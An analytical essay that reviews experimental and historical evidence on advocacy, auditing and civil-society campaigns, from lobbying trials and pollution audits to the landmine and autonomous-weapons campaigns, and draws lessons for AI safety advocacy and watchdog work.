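Other trials tested ways to get more action from a group's existing members. Hahrie Han tested different appeals on 3,750 members of a health-care campaign. Of the members sent a standard email, 3.7 percent signed a pledge, compared with 11 percent of those sent an email that quoted their own earlier survey answers. With the standard email, the group would have needed about three times as many members to collect as many signatures. Better organising can therefore substitute for growth, at least for an act as easy as signing a pledge.

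The public also responds to who delivers a message. Adam Berinsky gave about 1,600 Americans different accounts of a rumour that President Obama's health-care law would create "death panels". Support for the law was 51 percent among people who saw nothing about the rumour, 42 percent among those who read it without a correction, 48 percent among those who read a Republican's correction, and 37 percent among those who read a Democrat's. Each of the five groups had roughly 320 people, so gaps under about 8 points could be chance, and the Democrat's correction may not have lowered support. The Republican's correction did clearly better than the Democrat's, probably because readers expected a Republican to attack the law. Similarly, an AI executive who asks for regulation may convince people whom a safety campaigner can't.

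Radical groups can also affect how people see moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group alongside another group that was either moderate or radical. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderate group look more reasonable and raised support for it, but radical demands alone did not.

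This is some evidence that militant groups don't always damage their respectable allies. But the participants read descriptions that clearly separated the two groups, and opponents of a real movement have good reason to blur that distinction. The experiments also measured attitudes just after reading, not what legislators did after months of news about vandalism.

### Audits and inspections

Trials of monitoring come mostly from developing countries and measure what people did rather than what they said. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He had engineers dig up samples of the finished roads to estimate what each should have cost, then compared their estimates with what officials claimed to have spent. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced the gap by 8 percentage points.

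Olken also tested monitoring by villagers, inviting hundreds of people to meetings where officials had to account for the money and, in some villages, handing out anonymous comment forms. On average this made little difference. The invitations reduced theft from workers' wages, which villagers would have noticed losing, but not from building materials, where everybody shared the loss. As a side effect of the audits, officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives.

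As in Becker's model, officials stole less when someone who could punish them was more likely to catch them. The villagers had fewer powers and less reason to use them. Outside AI watchdogs, like the villagers, lack formal powers, but professional watchdogs are paid to monitor.

An audit that is certain to happen is still of little use if the auditor wants to please the company. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly selected some of 473 plants, assigned each an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.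 In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Both groups had the same number of audits, so the gain came entirely from changing whom the auditors answered to. Laws that require outside tests of AI models raise the same problem if the developer can choose the tester and decide whether to rehire it.

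Adding inspections without changing anything else achieved much less. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on the plants it suspected of polluting most, and it tended to save heavy penalties for extreme violations. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

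The three trials suggest that who monitors, and with what power, can matter more than how much monitoring there is. Doubling the number of AI watchdogs might achieve little if they could only read what companies chose to publish. A smaller number with access to internal test results and a regulator willing to act would have better prospects. But quantity mattered in Indonesia, where the auditors had real authority and very few projects had been audited before, so extra monitors may help a good deal once watchdogs have those powers.

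Volunteers may also give up if nobody acts on their reports. Porter Magee describes a trial by Mark Buntaine and colleagues with 1,905 people who had agreed to report on public services. Neither praise from local leaders nor nomination by a neighbour led them to report more, but evidence that the government was responding kept them reporting.

### Adding a whole team

Each of these trials changed only one thing, such as a call, a paragraph or an auditor's contract. The claim about AI safety concerns a larger change, in the number of people doing this work over several years. The evidence that comes closest to testing it is from campaigns against under-age drinking in the United States, which Porter Magee also reviews.

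A team led by Alexander Wagenaar randomly chose some of 15 communities in rural Minnesota and Wisconsin for an organising campaign. Over two and a half years, the organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings, recruited 2,415 residents and made 333 presentations. Their supporters pressed police, shops and event sponsors to stop alcohol reaching teenagers. Porter Magee reports that local institutions changed their practices, that bars and shops became less willing to serve young people, and that drinking-related behaviour changed among 18- to 20-year-olds. In a later trial in five communities in the Cherokee Nation, successful alcohol purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 percentage points.

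These trials measured the effect of organising on conduct and, partly, on harm, which the lobbying trials did not attempt. They are good evidence that adding organisers where there were few can change what businesses do. But one trial randomised only 15 communities and the other only five, so a few unusual towns could have strongly influenced the results. Both trials also compared having an organising team with having none, so they don't show what a second team would have added. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell beer to a teenager also gives up far less than a company that delays a new AI model.

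A funder could in principle run a comparable trial for AI by choosing 25 American states at random and paying for one full-time advocate in each. If 30 percent of the other states passed an AI safety law, chance alone could produce a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two groups, so the trial would reliably detect only a very large effect. States also copy each other's laws, which would shrink any gap the advocates produced, and a law in one large state can change what a developer does in all fifty. The trial would also have to measure laws rather than harm, because catastrophes are too rare to compare between states.

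## Statistical studies of places with more and fewer civil-society groups

Some cities and countries have many more campaigning and community groups than others, and the numbers change over time. Researchers can use these differences to study much larger changes in capacity than a few extra phone calls or briefings. But the groups aren't distributed at random. A place may have many groups because it has a serious problem, or because its people already want to fix it, and researchers could mistake either one for an effect of the groups.

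### Community groups and crime

Violent crime in large American cities fell by about half between 1990 and 2013, while thousands of local nonprofits opened. Sharkey, Torrats-Espinosa and Takyar (2017), in *Community and the Crime Decline*, asked whether the nonprofits caused some of the fall. They used tax registrations from 264 of the 300 largest cities to count groups working on crime prevention, neighbourhood development, drug abuse, job training or activities for young people. The density of these groups, measured as active groups per 100,000 residents, rose from about 14 to 52 on average.

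In any given year, cities with more of these groups also have more crime, presumably because people start anti-violence groups where there is violence. So Sharkey and colleagues compared each city with itself over time and removed trends common to all the cities. This controls for lasting differences between cities, but a crime wave could still prompt people to start groups, and an economic boom could both reduce crime and increase donations.

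To get around this, Sharkey and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the number of community groups but has no other connection with crime. Theirs was the number of nonprofits working on the arts, medical research and environmental protection. Both kinds of nonprofit multiply when more funding is available, and every ten extra arts, medical and environmental groups came with about six extra community groups. The researchers then used only the growth in community groups that these other nonprofits predicted. People don't usually found arts, medical or environmental nonprofits in response to crime, so this part of the growth shouldn't be a reaction to it.

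The table shows the estimated reduction in crime from ten more community groups per 100,000 residents:

| Comparison | Murder | Violent crime | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to year, without the instrument | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Year to year, with the instrument | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| 1990 to 2013, without the instrument | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 1990 to 2013, with the instrument | 12% | 10% | 7% |

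In a city of a million people, ten more groups per 100,000 residents means a hundred new groups. At the average murder rate in 2013, a 9 percent reduction would prevent about nine murders a year there. At the 1990 rate it would prevent about 18, so each new group would prevent more murders where the murder rate is higher.

The murder result is the most reliable. It stayed statistically significant in all seven alternative versions of the year-to-year analysis, while the result for violent crime did so in only two. Groups also predicted crime in later years but not in earlier ones, as one would expect if groups affected crime and not the reverse.

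The estimates that use the instrument all assume that arts, medical and environmental nonprofits are linked to crime only through community groups. This would be false if, for example, an influx of wealthy residents both brought museums to a city and reduced its crime. Sharkey and colleagues found that growth in these nonprofits was unrelated to earlier crime trends and only weakly related to unemployment. They also adjusted for changes in education and poverty. But a city can become more attractive to donors without much change in any of these figures. In the year-to-year estimates, ten more arts, medical and environmental groups were associated with about 5 percent fewer murders. If half of that reduction was not due to community groups, the estimated effect of ten community groups would fall from 9 percent to about 4.5 percent.

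The size of the effect is another reason to suspect that it is too high. The average city added 38 community groups per 100,000 residents, which at the year-to-year estimate would have cut its murder rate by 29 percent. That is more than half of the actual fall of 53 percent. Other researchers credit much of the fall to policing, imprisonment and the end of the crack epidemic, and crime also fell in Canada, Australia and much of western Europe. (Nonprofits were multiplying in several of those countries too.)

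The study can't show whether returns diminish, because its formula assumes that ten more groups cut crime by the same percentage whether a city already has ten or fifty. The study also counts a group with one volunteer the same as a group with fifty staff. Sharkey and colleagues think energetic leaders and staff probably matter more than the number of organisations.

The estimates for particular kinds of group could mislead a funder. Adding one drug-abuse group per 100,000 residents appears to cut murders by 23 percent, far more than adding one group of any kind does on average. But when several kinds of group grow together, this method divides the overall effect by each kind's share of the total, so rarer kinds automatically appear to have larger effects.

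Many of these nonprofits worked on the problem directly by running youth programmes or turning derelict land into parks, so the study is better evidence about defence-oriented work than about persuading legislators.

### Environmental groups and air pollution

Most of the evidence on campaigning groups compares countries. *Environmental Pressure Group Strength and Air Pollution* (Binder and Neumayer, 2004) uses pollution readings from up to 35 countries between 1977 and 1988. It measures the strength of environmental groups by their number per person, because figures for budgets and members were too hard to collect. It also controls for income, democracy, literacy and energy use. Where there were 10 percent more groups per person, sulphur dioxide levels were 5 to 9 percent lower, smoke about 6 percent lower, and heavy particulates about 1 percent lower.

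Other differences between countries probably explain part of this association. The analysis relies heavily on comparisons between countries, and its sulphur dioxide sample runs from Kenya and Pakistan to Switzerland. Countries with many environmental groups may also have competent inspectors, independent courts and voters who object to dirty air. If the groups caused the whole association, doubling their number would cut sulphur dioxide by 30 to 48 percent. It is hard to believe that a country with ten groups could achieve that by founding ten more.

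Dirty air can also prompt people to form groups, which would make the groups look less effective than they are. Binder and Neumayer tried to correct for this by using the general strength of civil society as an instrument, measured by the number of international organisations per head and their memberships. With this correction, 10 percent more groups were associated with 10 to 13 percent less sulphur dioxide. But a country with a strong civil society probably has many of the other advantages too, so the instrument has much the same problem as the count of groups.

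Binder and Neumayer tested their two instruments by checking whether they gave similar answers, but two measures of the same thing can give similar answers and both be wrong. The count of international organisations failed this test for heavy particulates, so they replaced it with the number of environmental groups in 1972, which may reflect the same lasting differences between countries.

Other studies don't settle whether groups bring about reform or appear where reform is already likely. Fredriksson, Neumayer and colleagues, in *Environmentalism, democracy, and pollution control*, found that environmental lobby groups tended to make policy stricter. But *Are left-wing party strength and corporatism good for the environment?*, which covers up to 21 rich countries, reports lower pollution where green and similar parties were stronger in parliament. People who vote for green parties are also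 likely to join environmental groups, so a study that counts only groups may attribute the parties' effect to the groups.

Civil-society groups and reform can also have a common cause abroad. Evans, Schofer and Hironaka (2020) argue that international organisations bring resources and media attention to local environmental movements. If the same organisations also press governments to pass environmental laws, a country will gain groups and laws together even if the groups achieve nothing.

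Opponents are also hard to measure. Bernhagen (2012) found that the organisational strength of business helped explain differences in air pollution among 15 rich countries. Binder and Neumayer used energy consumption as a proxy for the business lobby, but burning more fuel causes more pollution even if nobody lobbies.

A comparison of AI laws in California and Wyoming would have the same problems. California has more AI safety advocates, but it also has more AI companies, more AI experts, and legislators with their own reasons to take up the subject. Better evidence would come from a change in funding unrelated to local politics. For example, a foundation might lose money on the stock market and stop paying for advocates in some states but not others.

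### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Studies of lobbying often focus on famous fights, which may be unusual. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, instead took a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists were working on. They picked organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the busiest ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each for the most recent issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to pay rates for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues for about four years.

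Policy changed on 41 percent of the issues. Trade associations, professional associations and corporations in the study each spent an average of $2 million a year on lobbying, about five times as much as citizen groups, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*. Yet resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. One of the best predictors of success was whether a group was defending existing policy.

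Nearly 100 groups supported repealing a 3 percent tax on phone bills, no organised group opposed repeal, and only two members of the House voted against it. But the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus had disappeared. In another case, banks repeatedly failed to stop credit unions from expanding, despite having far more money. The credit unions had a good public image and a friendly regulator.

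Extra lobbyists may help even where studies find only a weak link between resources and success, because equally matched sides can offset each other's effects. If ten advocates face ten opponents on one bill and a hundred face a hundred on another, the simplest contest model gives each bill a 50 percent chance of passing, so the number of advocates seems to make no difference. But ten more advocates on the first bill would raise its chance to 67 percent if the other side didn't respond.

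In practice, the other side often responds. Baumgartner and colleagues observe that when a lot of money arrives on one side of an issue, others tend to mobilise too. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, explains that the sides also usually contained both rich and poor groups, which makes it less likely that all the money was on one side.

Baumgartner and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing the total resources of each side. But lobbyists also fight harder when they face a greater threat. A Cato Institute review points out that defenders of existing policy often don't need to mobilise at all, so they win while spending almost nothing, which makes spending look less useful than it is. Past lobbying may also have shaped the existing policy, so an industry can still be benefiting from money it spent decades ago.

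The kind of group that joins a campaign may matter more than the number of groups. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' resources cancel out, while the positions of a small set of long-established groups still affect which policies pass. If so, AI safety advocates might gain more from the support of one such group than from doubling their own staff.

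The sample also covers only issues that somebody was already lobbying on, so it can't show what the first advocate achieves on a neglected one. This limitation matters because, as Good Authority notes, business groups can pursue many issues at once, while groups with less money must concentrate on the biggest and most contested battles. A larger AI safety field could also work on obscure rules that attract less opposition.

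How long people work on an issue may matter as much as how many of them there are. The Progressive Policy Institute quotes the book's finding that significantly more issues had changed after four years than after two. Congress had discussed federal funding for babies' hearing tests for a decade before passing it as part of a larger bill. A field that employs fifty people for two years could easily miss an opening like that, while one that employs ten people for ten years might not.

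### When a newspaper closes

The decline of American local newspapers has created a natural experiment relevant to watchdog work, with circumstance taking the place of random assignment. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local paper closed, violations at nearby facilities of publicly listed companies rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

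Heese and colleagues used records of 26,450 violations, including pollution, unsafe workplaces and fraud, at 10,647 facilities between 2000 and 2017. They compared the change at each facility after its local paper closed with the change over the same period at facilities whose local papers survived. The increases are for the three years after a closure.

The increase appeared mainly at large companies and those that the local press had covered heavily, even when less prominent companies had facilities in the same county. A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners, but it would probably have affected the less prominent companies too.

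Heese and colleagues also used the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, as an instrument. Craigslist took advertising revenue from newspapers and pushed some out of business, and violations also increased after those closures. The instrument is imperfect because Craigslist also carried job advertisements and may have changed whom local companies hired.

The data include only violations that regulators detected and punished. A newspaper's closure probably makes detection less likely, so the true increase may be larger than 1.1 percent. Heese and colleagues also found that facilities released more toxic substances after newspapers closed, and that measure doesn't depend on a regulator imposing a penalty.

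The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one local newspaper. This is some of the most direct evidence here on marginal returns, and it suggests that a first monitor matters much more than a second. A new AI watchdog would therefore probably add most by checking something nobody else checks, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

### Rain on a rally

Growing support for a movement often leads to both larger protests and more votes, which makes it hard to tell whether the protests themselves affect elections. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem by using the weather on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States and rain kept people at home in some places. Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger afterwards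 and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts.

This study is better evidence for PauseAI's emphasis on numbers than the trials of constituents' calls, which each covered a single bill. But a storm covers many counties at once, so the study has fewer independent cases than rallies. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to turn its supporters into votes. AI safety protesters have no such party, so a larger crowd may do less for them until candidates start competing for their support.

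### Applying the results to a few global companies

A youth programme in Boston can reduce crime there, but a frontier AI developer releases the same model almost everywhere, so the number of AI safety groups per 100,000 residents means little in most places. The capacity of these groups matters most near the few people who make decisions about AI, such as company executives and lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and California. Protest and constituent pressure are partial exceptions, since members of Congress answer to voters in every district.

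Binder and Neumayer expected environmental groups to have less influence over carbon dioxide than over pollution such as smoke, because smoke harms a country's own people now, while carbon dioxide mostly harms other countries and later generations. The risk of an AI catastrophe resembles carbon dioxide because one country's restraint protects everyone and voters can't yet see the damage. Fraud and chatbots that harm children are more like smoke, because the victims are present and can complain to their own representatives. On this reasoning, a larger advocacy field might reduce everyday harms from AI well before it had much effect on catastrophic ones.

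The newspaper study is closer to AI watchdog work because it measured what companies did. But the newspapers operated alongside 44 agencies that could penalise violations, while many of AI companies' safety promises are voluntary. The national press also covers the largest AI companies constantly already, so a watchdog that only adds publicity may have little effect on them.

Heese and colleagues could detect a 1.1 percent change because they studied more than 10,000 facilities. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so nobody could detect a change of that size among them, and one company's decision about one model could easily outweigh it.

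## Campaigns on earlier technologies

Only a few campaigns have tried to ban or restrict a new technology across a country or the world, so researchers can't compare thousands of them the way Heese and colleagues compared industrial facilities. They instead trace causes within each case, using letters, votes, minutes and interviews to work out who changed their mind, when and why. If a minister drafted a ban before any campaigner contacted her, the campaign can't have given her the idea. If she wrote in her diary that voters' letters worried her, that is some evidence that the letters mattered, though she may have had other reasons she didn't write down.

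Accurate histories of famous victories can still mislead by leaving out similar campaigns that have not succeeded. Princess Diana publicised the harm that landmines do, and she may have helped a great deal in winning the treaty that banned them. But famous supporters are clearly not enough to win a treaty, since Stephen Hawking endorsed the goal of the campaign against autonomous weapons, and that campaign still has no treaty.

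Two campaigns that were similar in most ways but had different results are therefore more informative than one success. Anything they had in common can't explain the difference by itself, although it may still have been necessary for success. But even a well-matched pair usually differs in several ways, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered.

### Three attempts to ban a weapon

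Anti-personnel landmines explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaigns against them are useful to compare because both were run by coalitions of non-governmental organisations that lobbied diplomats, published expert reports and appealed to the public. Human Rights Watch was central to both, and people who had worked on the landmine campaign helped run the one against autonomous weapons.

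*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares these two campaigns with a third, against lasers designed to blind soldiers. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who were among the first to oppose autonomous weapons, but the article is mostly critical of the strategy used in the campaign against those weapons. The table uses the article's history of the campaigns, updated to November 2026.

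| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of campaign | 1992 | 1986 | 2013 |
| Coalition | More than 1,000 organisations | The Red Cross and a few others | 160 organisations in 66 countries (2020) |
| Important state allies | Canada, Belgium, France | Sweden, France, later the US | About 100 states, but not the US or Russia |
| Visible victims | Many | Few, but blindness is familiar | Few that anyone can identify |
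| Military value | Disputed | Limited | High |
| Decisions by | Two-thirds majority | Consensus | Consensus |
| Result | Treaty in 1997 | Ban in 1995 | No binding rules |

The landmine coalition was at least six times the size of the autonomous-weapons coalition in 2020, which fits the claim that more campaigners get better results. The laser campaign doesn't fit that claim, because it was the least organised of the three and still won a ban by consensus before armies had brought the weapons into general use.

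The Red Cross did much of this work without a public campaign. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings at which doctors, lawyers and military specialists examined what the lasers would do to people. The United States first opposed a ban but later led the support for one. This result is more encouraging for expert briefings than Camp and colleagues' trials in state legislatures, perhaps because the Red Cross started years before anyone drafted a text and had unusual authority.

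The ban also restricted armies very little. It covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if a beam sometimes blinded someone by accident. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, but the United States got the narrower wording in a closed meeting. A small campaign may have been enough because its demand was easy for powerful governments to accept.

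### How the landmine campaign got its treaty

Governments negotiated the laser ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members set rules on particular weapons, normally by consensus. The review conference that produced the ban also considered landmines but agreed only to weak restrictions that varied by type of mine.

Canada then offered to host separate negotiations, which began in 1996. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text. Governments signed the treaty after 14 months.

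The campaigners, the weapon and most of the arguments were the same in both sets of talks, so the new voting rules probably explain much of the difference in outcome. But Canada would have had little reason to host negotiations if other governments had been unwilling to attend. By then the campaign had collected data from field hospitals, publicised photographs of victims and published lists of governments that supported or opposed a ban. Several governments had already acted alone, including Belgium, which passed the first national ban. The campaign's capacity and the change of venue seem to have made each other more useful.

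The end of the Cold War is a rival explanation. Governments that no longer expected a land invasion had less need for minefields, and many had begun to think about the security of individuals as well as of borders. Campaigners also had studies showing that mines had little effect on who won a war, an argument that would have been harder to make in 1975.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

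Campaigners got autonomous weapons onto the international agenda. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* says a few academics had raised the subject since 2004, but other advocacy groups had almost entirely ignored them. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the weapons. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments almost unanimously credit civil society with putting the issue before the UN.

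One established organisation therefore seems to have achieved in about a year what a handful of specialists had failed to do in eight. Rosert and Sauer describe Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross as gatekeepers, because other groups tend to wait for them before taking up an issue. International talks followed when the gatekeepers took up the issue of small arms, but no talks took place on depleted uranium, which they neglected. This pattern could arise partly because gatekeepers choose issues that already look promising. In 2012, American drone strikes were making news around the world, which may have given Human Rights Watch an audience that the academics had lacked in 2004.

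Progress after 2013 was much slower. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal expert group first met in 2017, but it was only allowed to discuss the subject. In 2023 the CCW's members told the group to work until 2026 on possible elements of an agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, the campaign's own account, says that Russia held up that year's meeting for more than a day by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. The members had to continue informally, which kept campaigners out of what little substantive discussion took place.

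Meanwhile, the number of supportive governments grew. In 2020, 30 of the CCW's members backed a ban. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, 66 of them CCW members. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

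At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two years to write the instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished, binding treaty by the end of 2026.

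One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. The campaign has moved governments from discussing the weapons to drafting rules for them, but after 13 years and a large gain in support, no government has a new legal duty.

### Why more support did not produce a ban

The voting threshold explains part of this, as it does in a legislature. The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a treaty no matter how many others support it. A two-thirds rule would require 86 votes, which the campaign might already have if most of the 100 supportive countries are CCW members.

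Rosert and Sauer recommended in 2020 that campaigners press the CCW to vote by majority, which they say its rules permit. Others want to move the negotiations out of the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argues that ten years of talks in the CCW were not wasted, because governments had to see it fail before they would negotiate elsewhere. This is plausible, since the landmine negotiations began that way. But the argument is also convenient for a campaign without a treaty, because it allows any delay to count as preparation. In November 2026 governments stayed in the CCW and gave it two more years.

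When a group of states can negotiate a weapons ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) depends on more than the group's size. Rosert and Sauer thought that 30 supporters were too few to do so for autonomous weapons, yet only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster bombs when Norway invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. That effort, which Norway was willing to lead and several European middle powers supported, produced a treaty in 2008. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer could find no government leading a similar effort on autonomous weapons, and Norway and Canada had been fairly quiet on the issue.

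Autonomous weapons are also harder to campaign against. They can react faster than any human operator and keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio link, so armies would give up much more under a ban than they did with blinding lasers. They are difficult to define, since autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and switch on for only some tasks. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost a leg, but autonomous weapons cause no typical injury and may look the same from the outside as remotely controlled ones. The political scientists Horowitz and Macdonald likewise argue that many of the factors behind the landmine campaign's success are missing for autonomous weapons.

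Rosert and Sauer think the campaign made its task harder by copying its predecessors. The phrase "killer robots" attracts journalists, but it makes the weapons sound like science fiction and so less urgent. The argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers will weaken if machines get better at it. They would rather campaigners argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, and asked for a duty of human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. If they are right, a campaign with twice the staff and the same message would still have struggled. But they acknowledge that three cases can't show which factors matter most, and no one has run the campaign with their preferred message.

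A successful ban on autonomous weapons might also do harm. Rosert and Sauer accept that these weapons could come to follow the laws of war as well as remotely operated ones do, or better. Nobody knows yet whether they will, but if they do, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

### Whether the landmine ban lasted

Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that the landmine treaty had almost ended the use, production and trade of these weapons. The treaty also influenced the United States, which has never joined it. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how campaigners and American politicians kept confronting US officials with the gap between their humanitarian statements and their policy. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the ban.

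The ban has weakened since then. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in mid-2025 that they would leave the treaty. Ukraine, which is still a member, said in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia, and has since made and used new mines. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland wants to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

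These withdrawals are unusually good evidence that military value matters. All five countries lie on or near Russia's border, and they left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made a land attack seem possible again. The campaign still had its organisations, treaty and famous supporters. The five left despite concern from more than 100 Nobel laureates and at least 22 member states, and despite a petition signed by at least 80,000 people.

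Most members stayed, however. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162, including Lebanon, which joined recently. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. That total is little help in judging whether the treaty works. Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, had just over half of the casualties, according to the figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and nobody knows how many people would have been hurt without the treaty.

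### Nuclear power, crops, the internet and facial recognition

Campaigns on civilian technologies had other opponents, and often other ways to win.

| Campaign | Capacity and action | Result | Rival explanation | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Local alliances; lawsuits; more than 1,400 arrests at one site in 1977 | Some plants blocked or delayed | Rising costs, weak demand, the Three Mile Island accident | More than 90 reactors still run; two new ones opened in 2023 and 2024 |
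| Nuclear power, Germany | Mass protests from the 1970s; a Green party from 1980 | Last reactors closed in 2023 | The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents | No reactor has reopened |
| Genetically modified crops, Europe | Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and others; pressure on supermarkets | Approvals stopped from 1998 to 2004 | Food scares, retailers, protection of farmers | Little cultivation, but large imports of animal feed |
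| SOPA and PIPA, US | Thousands of websites; millions of petition signatures | Congress shelved both bills in January 2012 | Technology companies, White House doubts | Neither bill returned, though similar ideas have |
| Police facial recognition, US | Civil liberties groups and local coalitions | City bans from 2019 | Police made little use of it; the protests of 2020 | Some places weakened their bans within two years |

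American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates had made long construction projects expensive, so most of those cancellations would probably have happened without protests. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But cost and campaigning aren't entirely separate explanations. Environmental groups won a 1971 court ruling that forced regulators to examine each plant's environmental effects more closely. Closer reviews could delay a plant, and delays cost more when interest rates are high.

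Opponents of nuclear power had the clearest effect where they could stop a particular plant. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an evacuation plan for the area around each reactor, which made local cooperation necessary. Local opposition kept officials in Suffolk County, New York, from cooperating on the Shoreham plant. The officials decided that nobody could safely evacuate Long Island and refused to take part in the planning. The plant never ran commercially, though its owner had spent more than $5 billion on it.

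In Germany the anti-nuclear movement gained a share of national power. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998, and that government passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, with a state election two weeks away. The accident can't be the whole explanation, because France and Britain kept their reactors. Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement, a party that could take votes from the government, and other power stations to fall back on. France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors, would have found it much harder to close them.

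Germany's campaign against nuclear power succeeded, but some of that success probably did more harm than good. Germany closed reactors while coal plants, whose smoke kills people, were still running. Closing the coal plants first would very likely have avoided deaths and carbon emissions. Many of the same campaigners also supported the subsidies that helped make solar power cheap, so the movement's total effect is difficult to judge.

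The campaign against genetically modified crops also benefited from an unrelated disaster. In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in people. When shipments of modified soya reached Europe later that year, consumers had just learned not to trust official assurances about food. Campaigners pressed supermarkets, and by 1999 the main British chains were removing modified ingredients from their own products. Once one chain had acted, its competitors had a commercial reason to follow, and shoppers gained nothing obvious from the modified version.

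European farmers who faced American competition also had reason to welcome the restrictions. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the EU over its delays in approving the crops. Still, substitutes seem to have mattered a great deal. Supermarkets could find ordinary soya for their own products, but livestock farmers would have struggled to replace the modified soya in animal feed, and Europe went on importing it.

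Opposition to genetically modified crops may have done harm outside Europe. Scientists engineered golden rice to supply vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill children. In 2021 the Philippines approved the rice for farmers to grow, but a court withdrew the approval in 2024 after Greenpeace and local farmers' groups brought a case. Technical problems had already delayed the rice for years, so campaigners are responsible for only part of the delay. Its benefits in ordinary use are also uncertain.

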